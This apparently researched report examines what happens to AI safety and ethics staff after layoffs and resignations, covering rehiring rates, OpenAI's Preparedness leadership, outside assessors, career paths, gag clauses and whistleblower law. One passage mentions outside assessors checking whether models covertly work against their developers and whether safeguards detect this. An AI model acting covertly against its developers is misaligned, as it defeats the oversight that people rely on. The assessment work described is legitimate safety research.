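Ella Irwin's return to Twitter comes closest to the popular story of companies hiring these workers back. She joined as a vice-president of product in June 2022 and left that autumn, in the first days of Elon Musk's ownership. Twitter soon asked her back because so many others were resigning, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A Twitter executive who left the company when Elon Musk took over* (Kantrowitz, 2022). Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, resigned on 10 November, and Irwin replaced him within about a week.

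It is unclear whether Irwin had resigned or lost her job the first time. Musk also brought back other leaders, some of whom he had laid off, to help persuade colleagues to stay. Fewer than half of the remaining staff of almost 4,000 had accepted his demand that they commit to an "extremely hardcore" company. Twitter was short of managers of every kind that week, so her return is weak evidence of how much the company valued safety work.

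Aleksander Madry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, resigned from the company in May 2026 and announced his return on 19 October. In a post reproduced in La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026), he wrote that leaving had become "more of a sabbatical". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to come back to work on the pace of AI progress and its implications. His return didn't reverse a cut, because he had not run Preparedness since 2024 and said he left to make AI more useful to people.

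The third person is Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's Safety Systems team until November 2024 and then co-founded a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. She stepped down from the start-up in late July 2026 because of her health. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining, according to TNW's *She left the AI race over her health*. Her new subject is recursive self-improvement, the effort to build AI that builds better AI. OpenAI's safety staff study this as a source of danger, but it is unclear how much of her job is about controlling it, so OpenAI may not have rehired her for safety work.

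OpenAI also takes back researchers who never worked on safety. In January 2026 it rehired Barret Zoph and two colleagues from the start-up Thinking Machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*. Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph, reportedly for "unethical conduct", and OpenAI's head of products said her company did not share its concerns. Some researchers are bound to return to a former employer if the leading developers are, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes them, one connected system that hires from the same small pool.

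Madry returned in a month when OpenAI lost at least four people who worked on safety. The company had just dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major releases, resigned at the beginning of October and published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture broken.

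No laid-off member of the ethics teams at Twitter, Microsoft or Twitch has publicly returned to the same employer. A few may have returned unnoticed, since journalists rarely report a junior researcher's new job.

### How often do laid-off workers return?

Visier, a company that analyses staff data, found that 5.3 per cent of laid-off workers went back to their old employer. Its data covered 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, according to an Axios report relayed by Lenta.ru's *Уволенные из-за ИИ сотрудники стали возвращаться в прежние офисы* (2025). The figure is safer to read as a rate for laid-off workers in general, although the article treats the returners as people whom AI had replaced. Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios that AI may simply be a convenient explanation for layoffs.

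Twitter laid off 16 members of its ethics team and Microsoft about seven. If each of these roughly 23 people had an independent 5.3 per cent chance of returning, about one would have gone back on average, and there would be about a 29 per cent chance that nobody did. The lack of known returns from these two teams is therefore no reason to think that companies avoid ethics staff in particular when they rehire.

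Some published figures are much higher. SHL, which sells hiring assessments, surveyed more than 1,000 workers in the United States in June and July 2026. Of these, 19.1 per cent said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, according to UA.News' *19.1% of US workers asked to return after AI replacement*.

The 19.1 per cent figure can't be right for the whole country. The United States has roughly 160 million people in work, so it would mean about 30 million people. By October, employers had publicly blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts layoffs. That count misses cuts that employers explain in other ways, but it would have to be about 250 times too low for the 19.1 per cent figure to be right. Some respondents probably understood the question loosely, or the sample was unusual.

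Other surveys cover companies instead of workers. Orgvue, which makes workforce-planning software, found that 32 per cent of organisations that had dismissed people because of AI later had to rehire staff, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*. The recruitment firm Robert Half found that about 29 per cent of companies had rehired for the exact roles they had cut, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*.

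Both can be true alongside Visier's 5.3 per cent. If 100 companies lay off 100 people each, and 30 of those companies take back 18 people each, then 30 per cent of the companies have rehired but only 5.4 per cent of the workers have returned. Surveys of employers also count a company as rehiring when it fills the old job with someone new.

Another reason these surveys are a poor guide to ethics teams is that the companies in them mostly cut jobs they expected software to do, and hired again when the software fell short. In June 2026, for example, Ford hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers after its AI quality-control tools had not worked as expected. No company claimed in 2022 or 2023 that software could replace its ethics researchers. Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's 2023 cuts as a return to "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", according to CNN's *Tech layoffs raise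 new alarms about how platforms protect users* (2023). A company that cuts jobs because it wants fewer people in those roles has no software failure to prompt it to rehire.

Content moderation is different because companies do automate it. If mass rehiring happens anywhere in safety work, it will most likely be there.

SHL's survey is limited evidence, but only 6.6 per cent of its American respondents said they would never go back to a former employer. About half said they would want a large pay rise, and more than 40 per cent said they would want written guarantees of job security. Safety staff who resigned in protest might be more reluctant, but most laid-off people would probably at least consider an offer.

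### OpenAI's head of Preparedness, 2023–26

OpenAI's head of Preparedness post is an example of what usually happens instead of rehiring. Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first to hold the post when OpenAI created the team in 2023.

When OpenAI moved its head of Preparedness to other work in July 2024, Sam Altman said that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng, would take over. Weng left a few months later. In July 2025 Quiñonero Candela announced that he was leaving Preparedness to run recruiting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this left Preparedness without a dedicated permanent head.

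The company advertised the job on the last weekend of December 2025, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman named cybersecurity and harm to users' mental health among the problems the new person would face, and called it "a stressful job", according to Fortune (2025). The advertisement asked for experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance, and for someone who could turn research findings into working controls.

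In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that the technology carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was little time to deal with them. About five months later, OpenAI moved him to a narrower job in its July reorganisation.

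| Period | Who was responsible | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 – July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI moved him to reasoning research |
| July 2024 – Nov 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng | Weng left OpenAI |
| Nov 2024 – July 2025 | Quiñonero Candela | He moved to recruiting |
| July 2025 – Feb 2026 | No dedicated head | OpenAI hired from outside |
| Feb 2026 – July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He took a narrower job |
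| Since the end of July 2026 | Research leaders for each subject, under Saachi Jain | Current arrangement |

Responsibility for Preparedness at OpenAI changed hands five times in about two years, and none of the changes involved layoffs. OpenAI chose insiders every time except once, when it hired someone from a competitor. His move increased OpenAI's safety staff but not the industry's total.

The seven-month gap in 2025 and 2026 probably had more to do with priorities than with a shortage of candidates. OpenAI waited about five months before advertising and then found someone within weeks, though it may have searched privately first. Testing continued during the gap. Johannes Heidecke's work as head of Safety Systems included the preparedness evaluations, according to TNW, so the company still had a senior person in charge of the tests, but no one whose only job was to think about catastrophic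 risk.

Madry's new role overlaps with his old one. He and Pachocki are to work out which safety controls the most capable models need before release, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Neither man gave a formal title for the role. If Madry has staff and a say over releases, OpenAI has partly re-created the post it split up in July. If he only advises the chief scientist, he has influence over strategy, but the research leaders under Jain still have the responsibility.

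### New teams for old work

In July 2026 OpenAI set up a team called Strategic Futures, which seems to re-create an earlier function. Its head, Dean Ball, had been an AI adviser at the White House and a main drafter of the American government's AI Action Plan. He started on 6 July, at about the time that Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, announced his resignation. The team works on public policy, including proposals to governments. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026) reports that it also works with technical staff on internal questions, such as how to govern self-improving models and how advanced AI will affect jobs.

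The AGI Readiness team and Achiam used to handle some of those questions. Achiam was a researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning and its safety, whereas Ball's background is in policy. Ball reports to the chief strategy officer, and his team also has to make OpenAI's case to governments. A public advocate for the company may find it awkward to write, as Miles Brundage did when he left AGI Readiness, that the company isn't ready. The size of Ball's team is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is larger or smaller than the groups whose subjects it has taken up.

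Microsoft has a stronger claim that it rebuilt what it cut, or at least hired more people than it laid off. When it closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, it mentioned only "hundreds" of people working on responsible AI, and a representative told Bove that ethics was still a cornerstone of its research. That May, Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Microsoft later put the total at more than 400 by the end of 2023.

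By that count, Microsoft added at least 50 people in about seven months, several times the number who lost their jobs when the team closed. But the earliest figure dates from after the closure, so the count can't show whether the total rose or fell in March. Nearly two-thirds of the people in the May count also had other duties, and such a total can grow when managers add this work to an engineer's existing job.

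Microsoft has not said how many of the 400 work on product design, where former members of Ethics and Society saw a gap, or whether the 400 include any of the laid-off members.

### X's new moderators

X (Twitter until 2023) made the deepest cuts and later announced some of the most specific hiring. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to obtain X's staffing numbers and published them in January 2024. They show staffing just before Musk bought the company in October 2022 and at the end of May 2023.

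| X's trust and safety staff worldwide | Oct 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

Later that month X said it would hire 100 full-time moderators for a new centre in Austin, Texas, to focus on combating child sexual exploitation. If it hired all of them and lost nobody else, it would directly employ about 150 moderators, more than when Musk took over, but its total including contractors would still be about 260 lower than it was then.

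The new centre also did not replace the 224 engineers. Moderators decide what to do with posts that users or software have flagged, and safety engineers build that software. A platform with more moderators and far fewer engineers may answer complaints sooner but find less abuse on its own.

X was slower to fill its top safety job. Irwin left again in June 2023, and the company didn't name a successor until April 2024, when it promoted Kylie McRoberts, an existing employee, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's X names new head of safety* (2024). So X had no head of safety to run the Austin centre when it made its promise about the moderators there.

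### Contractors, software and outside assessors

The Australian figures don't support the idea that X replaced its own moderators with contractors. Contractors already made up 96 per cent of its moderators in October 2022, and their number then fell. Their share rose to 98 per cent because the number of moderators X employed directly fell by a larger proportion.

Twitch is a more likely case of a company replacing laid-off staff with contractors. A former employee told CNN that outsourcing had made the 2023 cuts easier, but doubted that the work would transfer well because Twitch's video is live and nobody can check it before viewers see it. This is one laid-off worker's account, and Twitch has not published contractor numbers that could confirm it.

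The market research firm Forrester expected companies to reverse about half of the layoffs they blamed on AI, mostly by hiring cheaper workers abroad. Gartner, another research firm, predicted that by 2027 half of the businesses that cut customer service jobs because of AI would refill them under different job titles. Both forecasts cover office and service work in general. If they also held for moderation, companies would hire contractors in other countries rather than bring back the moderators who used to do the work in Dublin or Singapore.

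In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its models and safety work from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

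The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to cut off METR, but so far it has not. The outside assessors don't replace employees the way a moderation contractor does. They can publish some of what they find, which few employees can, but OpenAI has not given them the power to stop a release. They also need people inside the company to explain its systems, as Korbak did for METR.

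### What comes before new hiring

In most of these cases some bad news preceded the hiring.

| Hiring | Date | What had just happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin returns to Twitter | Nov 2022 | Mass resignations, including the head of trust and safety | None |
| X announces 100 moderators | Jan 2024 | Regulator published its staffing cuts; a US Senate hearing on child safety was days away | Child safety |
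| OpenAI advertises for a head of Preparedness | Dec 2025 | Post empty for about five months | Mental health and cybersecurity harms |
| OpenAI hires Scandinaro | Feb 2026 | A new coding model rated "high" for cyber risk | "Extremely powerful models" on the way |
| Madry returns to OpenAI | Oct 2026 | The model Astra rated "Critical" for cyber risk in September | Safety challenges of more capable AI |
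| OpenAI names four outside assessors | Nov 2026 | Hugging Face attack, disclosed in July | Independent scrutiny, and a White House accord |

X's announcement has the most suspicious timing. The company announced the centre just before its chief executive was due to answer senators' questions on the subject the new moderators would work on. X had already made most of its cuts six months earlier, and the hearing would seem a less likely cause if it had announced the centre then.

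California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents can't have prompted the company's policy of giving outside assessors more access. California sued in the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors, but Altman had already promised the policy on 12 September, following Anthropic. The lawsuit may have affected when OpenAI published the names. Similarly, OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness before it disclosed the coding model's rating, so the disclosure can't have prompted the advertisement, although managers may already have known the rating.

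The other dates are weaker evidence than they look. A large AI company has a product launch, a lawsuit or an embarrassing incident almost every month, so nearly anyone it hires will arrive shortly after one. To show that incidents cause hiring, someone would need to compare hiring in the months after an incident with hiring in quiet months, counting all safety hires, not only the few that made the news.

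Companies can also announce a rehire well after deciding on it. OpenAI confirmed Weng's return a day after she left her start-up, so they had probably discussed it before she left. Its head of products said the company had been working on Zoph's return for several weeks, although the news broke just after he lost his job. If a scandal had hit OpenAI during those weeks, reporters could easily have mistaken it for the reason he came back.

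## Where do the workers go, and what limits their movement?

Few safety and ethics staff return to a former employer, but many stay in the field. The best-known technical safety researchers have mostly joined rival AI developers or founded start-ups, while the best-known ethics researchers have gone to non-profits, universities and smaller companies. People from both groups have also worked for governments.

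News reports about where AI safety and ethics workers went next can show which moves are possible, but not how common they are. Nearly everyone whose next job made the news had led a team, co-founded a company or left after a public dispute. A junior analyst who moved to a bank's risk department, or left AI altogether, would be missing from these reports.

### From one AI developer to another

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within two weeks. He went to lead research on much the same problem his Superalignment team had studied. John Schulman followed him to Anthropic in August but stayed only about six months. He then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Lilian Weng co-founded. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started that company in February 2025 and brought about 20 of her old colleagues with her, according to Verdict's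 *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*

Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-leader, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had not released a product. Sutskever had also been OpenAI's chief scientist, and few people leaving a safety job could raise money on that scale. But technical safety researchers often know how to build models as well as test them, so rivals and investors may want them for reasons that have little to do with safety.

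According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the people who care most about safety leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. It concludes that safety expertise collects outside the largest developer, where it has little direct effect on OpenAI's models. Leike and Schulman fit this pattern, but Dylan Scandinaro, who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Weng, who returned to OpenAI this summer, do not. The conclusion also seems too strong for published research, since OpenAI can copy any method Anthropic publishes. It is more convincing about influence inside the company, because a researcher at Anthropic can't object to an OpenAI launch in a meeting.

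### Retention and switching between laboratories

Two sets of figures cover movement between the laboratories, but neither separates safety staff from other employees. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in a large database, measured how well companies had kept the people they hired over the previous two years. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and calculated how many people each company hired for every one who left (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

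| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Recent hires retained (SignalFire) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 80% | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 67% | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 in mid-2026 | 78% | 27% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | No figure | No figure |

The number of hires per departure depends heavily on growth. A company with a steady headcount hires one person for each one who leaves, even if hardly anyone leaves. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in 2023. Part of the fall in that ratio since then may reflect slower growth rather than unhappier staff.

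Combining the ratio with the growth rate gives a rough estimate of departures. For every 100 researchers and engineers at the start of a year, about 7 would leave Anthropic and about 21 would leave OpenAI. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone, but Anthropic also ranks ahead of OpenAI in SignalFire's retention figures.

These rates are much lower than the one Daniel Kokotajlo estimated for OpenAI's AGI safety staff, nearly half of whom he said left within several months of 2024. If he is right, safety researchers were leaving OpenAI far faster than its researchers and engineers usually do. But they were a small group in an unusually bad year, so the gap may not hold in other periods.

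Movement between the companies favoured Anthropic. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported from SignalFire's data that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. If SignalFire did not adjust for company size, part of that gap arises because OpenAI and DeepMind had more engineers who could leave.

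Zeki left out managers, executives and non-technical staff, so its figures don't cover most ethics and governance workers or the heads of safety teams, whose exits make the news.

### Where fellowship graduates go

Many people enter technical safety work through fellowships, which are short, paid research placements with a mentor. MATS, one of the largest programmes, says that about 80 per cent of its 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of those start-ups is Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

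MATS uses such figures to attract applicants, and they are hard to collect without bias. According to an analysis of a 2025 MATS alumni survey, which 123 people answered, engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. If 90 per cent of the respondents worked in safety but only half of the other 323 alumni did, the share among all alumni would be about 61 per cent, which would still be high for a training programme.

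The programme is also selective. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120, or one in 18, received offers. The fellows' later success is therefore weak evidence about the chances of an ordinary engineer or an ethics worker who has just lost a job.

### Non-profits

Beth Barnes worked on alignment at OpenAI before starting an evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI himself. Her team became a separate organisation, METR, at the end of 2023. Less than three years later, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

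Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress and is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2024 he and William Saunders, a former colleague at OpenAI, wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the safety bill SB 1047. They said OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", Goldman reported. The bill failed, but Wiener later wrote SB 53, which now protects some safety staff who report dangers. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, also founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of AI developers.

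Timnit Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. Alex Hanna, a sociologist on Google's Ethical AI team, joined her as director of research.

People who move to non-profits can criticise their former employers, but some non-profits depend on those companies' cooperation. METR needs access to unreleased models and internal records, which OpenAI can refuse. DAIR mostly studies harms that people outside the companies can document, so Google has less power to obstruct its work. But an outside critic of a finished product cannot stop its release.

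### How ethics staff compare

Margaret Mitchell, who co-led a team at Google with Gebru, joined Hugging Face in 2021. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, took a fellowship at Harvard and co-founded Humane Intelligence. This non-profit invites the public to test AI models, much as her "bias bounty" had at Twitter. Kristian Lum, a researcher on Chowdhury's Twitter team, went to the University of Chicago and later to Google DeepMind.

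Unlike Leike, none of these people moved straight into an equivalent job at another large AI developer. That may have been their choice, since Gebru, for example, wanted to work independently of technology companies. Chowdhury and Lum also had worse timing. They lost their jobs in November 2022, when several companies that might have hired them were cutting their own ethics teams, whereas Leike left OpenAI while Anthropic was growing fast.

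Workers' training also limits where they can go. Ethics teams often included people from outside engineering, such as the designers and philosophers at Microsoft. SignalFire (2026) found that 12 large technology companies were hiring 11 per cent fewer engineers than in 2019, but 48 per cent fewer designers and 39 per cent fewer product managers. A designer from Microsoft's Ethics and Society team would therefore have found it much harder to get a similar job than an engineer from the team.

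Gebru, Mitchell and Lum all have technical doctorates and found good jobs. The divide between the two groups may therefore have more to do with whether someone can build models than with whether they work on fairness or loss of control. Most of the ethics staff at Microsoft and Meta moved to another job at the same company, so we can learn little about them from the famous departures.

### To and from universities

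Universities often let professors take a year or two of leave, which makes it easy to try working at a company and go back. Aleksander Madry was on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he joined OpenAI. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on safety at OpenAI for two years and returned to his post in 2024. Zico Kolter kept his professorship when he joined OpenAI's board.

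Returning to a university is harder for someone without a post to go back to, because universities hire researchers largely on their publications. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The rules made it particularly difficult to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. Finding weaknesses is a large part of a safety researcher's job, so those researchers may leave with fewer publications than equally able colleagues. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

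### Government institutes as employers

The British and American governments run institutes that test frontier models, and both have recruited from the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI's governance staff and is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

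The American institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency.

In February 2025 the new Trump administration prepared to dismiss about 500 of NIST's probationary staff, according to press reports at the time. Probationary staff are recent recruits with weaker protection against dismissal, and NIST's AI Safety Institute had many of them because it was barely a year old. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left that month and later joined Anthropic.

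The job of CAISI director became even less secure in 2026. Collin Burns, one of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, went on to work at Anthropic. In April 2026 the administration chose him to lead CAISI, then removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Testing frontier models nearly requires experience at a frontier developer, but that experience also disqualified Burns.

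Other changes have made the centre less attractive to researchers. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In October The Information reported that three senior officials would move to the White House (cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had lost more staff by November and that, according to former officials, its remaining leaders had to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcomed the closer link, arguing that it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

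The American institute is short of money. Congress gave it $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. ABC News put that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the funding. The ratios differ because Transformer counted a government loan that raised the American total to about $15 million, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

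Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the people the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service. This would probably attract people who could not afford to live on a government salary for a whole career. But an evaluator on a two-year tour might soon seek a job at one of the companies whose models they test.

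Christiano made an unusual move in the opposite direction. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the commercial arm's board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Raj described him as still advising the US government, so his government and OpenAI roles may have overlapped.

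Christiano has returned to OpenAI, a former employer, as a board member, with a standing that few returning employees have. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The statement suggests that a board member can speak freely, at least on the day of joining.

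### Contracts that forbid criticism

Leaving a company in protest puts pressure on it mainly if people outside learn why. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies are scared their own staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", because this would make it harder to hire and keep people. A non-disparagement clause protects a company's hiring by keeping possible recruits from hearing why someone left.

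In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said that the equity he expected to give up made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

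Altman said OpenAI had never carried out the threat, but an employee deciding whether to sign could not have known that, and anyone who signed to be safe then had to keep quiet. Departures before May 2024 are also hard to interpret, because a researcher who left without complaint may have had none or may have signed.

In June 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop applying non-disparagement agreements to concerns about risk, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. A few weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

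Similar terms became public at Google DeepMind in London in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries and told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life." Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had challenged it in a formal disclosure in September without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

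Other DeepMind staff then found the clause in their own contracts. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984". According to NDTV, one told The Washington Post that the public often learns of AI's harms only when employees speak out.

Google partly gave way. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A few days later a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment ended. New recruits still can't disparage the company while they work there, and existing contracts keep the lifetime ban. Staff want Google to amend those contracts too. An executive's assurance protects people who have left less than a contract change would, because a later executive could withdraw it and former employees could then be sued.

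Liguori spoke to the BBC before Google made any promise, so the clause did not silence her. *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, in Financial Express, reports that Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June over the same kind of military contract and published his reasons. Three people spoke out, but the clause may have silenced others, and nobody can count the colleagues who read their contracts and decided not to speak.

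### Waiting periods, shares and visas

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. California does not enforce these clauses, and since 2023 its ban has also covered agreements signed elsewhere, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. That is one reason Leike could change employers in under two weeks. British courts will enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

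Contract clauses have made some DeepMind staff wait six to twelve months before starting a new job, according to HR Grapevine (2025). "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year? That's forever in AI," a former employee said, as quoted by TechSpot. Google said it used the clauses selectively and in line with market standards. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, announced in June 2026 that he was joining Anthropic, but he can't start until 2027, according to The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*, which cites Bloomberg.

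A delay may hurt safety staff more than it hurts Jumper, who is not a safety researcher, because knowledge of how to get round one model's safeguards may be out of date after two new releases. However, a non-compete clause normally applies to competitors, and a non-profit or government institute is unlikely to count as one. For a safety researcher leaving DeepMind in London, the AI Security Institute may be the only large employer in the field that can offer an immediate start.

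Shares, by contrast, discourage workers from leaving. They usually vest over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. Suppose Norvane, the invented company, grants a tester $1 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $375,000 and gives up $625,000. A rival company can offer her a new grant to make up the difference, but METR or a university can't. Unvested shares are a stronger barrier to leaving the industry than to moving within it.

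Vested shares can also keep people quiet. Employees of a private company often can't sell their shares until it lists on a stock market or arranges a sale, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list. A former employee who still holds shares could lose money by damaging the company's reputation, even if no clause forbids criticism.

Foreign workers' right to stay in the country may depend on their job. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The deadline is the same whether the person resigned over safety or was laid off. It favours large companies that already have lawyers to file the paperwork, and makes it risky to spend six months setting up a non-profit. Most American government jobs are open only to citizens, which rules out CAISI for many researchers.

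Visa rules affect a large part of the field. About half of MATS fellows come from abroad, and the programme sponsors J-1 exchange visas for those who need them, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). These visas are temporary, so a fellow who wants to stay in the United States must find an employer willing to sponsor another visa.

### What whistleblower law covers

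British law overrides some contracts that forbid criticism. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure qualifies only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems listed in the Act, including a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety.

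The rest of the clause still applies. A DeepMind researcher who revealed evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have a good claim to protection, because that is a danger to health. A researcher who called Google's military contracts shameful would probably have none, because an opinion about a lawful contract doesn't reveal any of the failures listed in the Act. The Act makes it fairly easy to tell an employer but sets stricter conditions for telling a newspaper. For example, a worker who goes to a newspaper must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have raised the matter elsewhere first or have a good reason for not doing so.

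One DeepMind employee said of the clause, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Most people can't tell in advance whether a tribunal would treat their information as a protected disclosure, so even a partly void clause may deter them from disclosing it.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published in 2024, objected that ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that concerned its signatories broke no law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of that gap. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or to punish them for reporting it, even if no law has been broken. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute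 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out most people who work on bias, and engineers who come across a danger by accident. California's general whistleblower law still covers both groups, but mainly when they report suspected breaches of the law. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the power to act on the problem, which excludes reports to journalists and private safety organisations.

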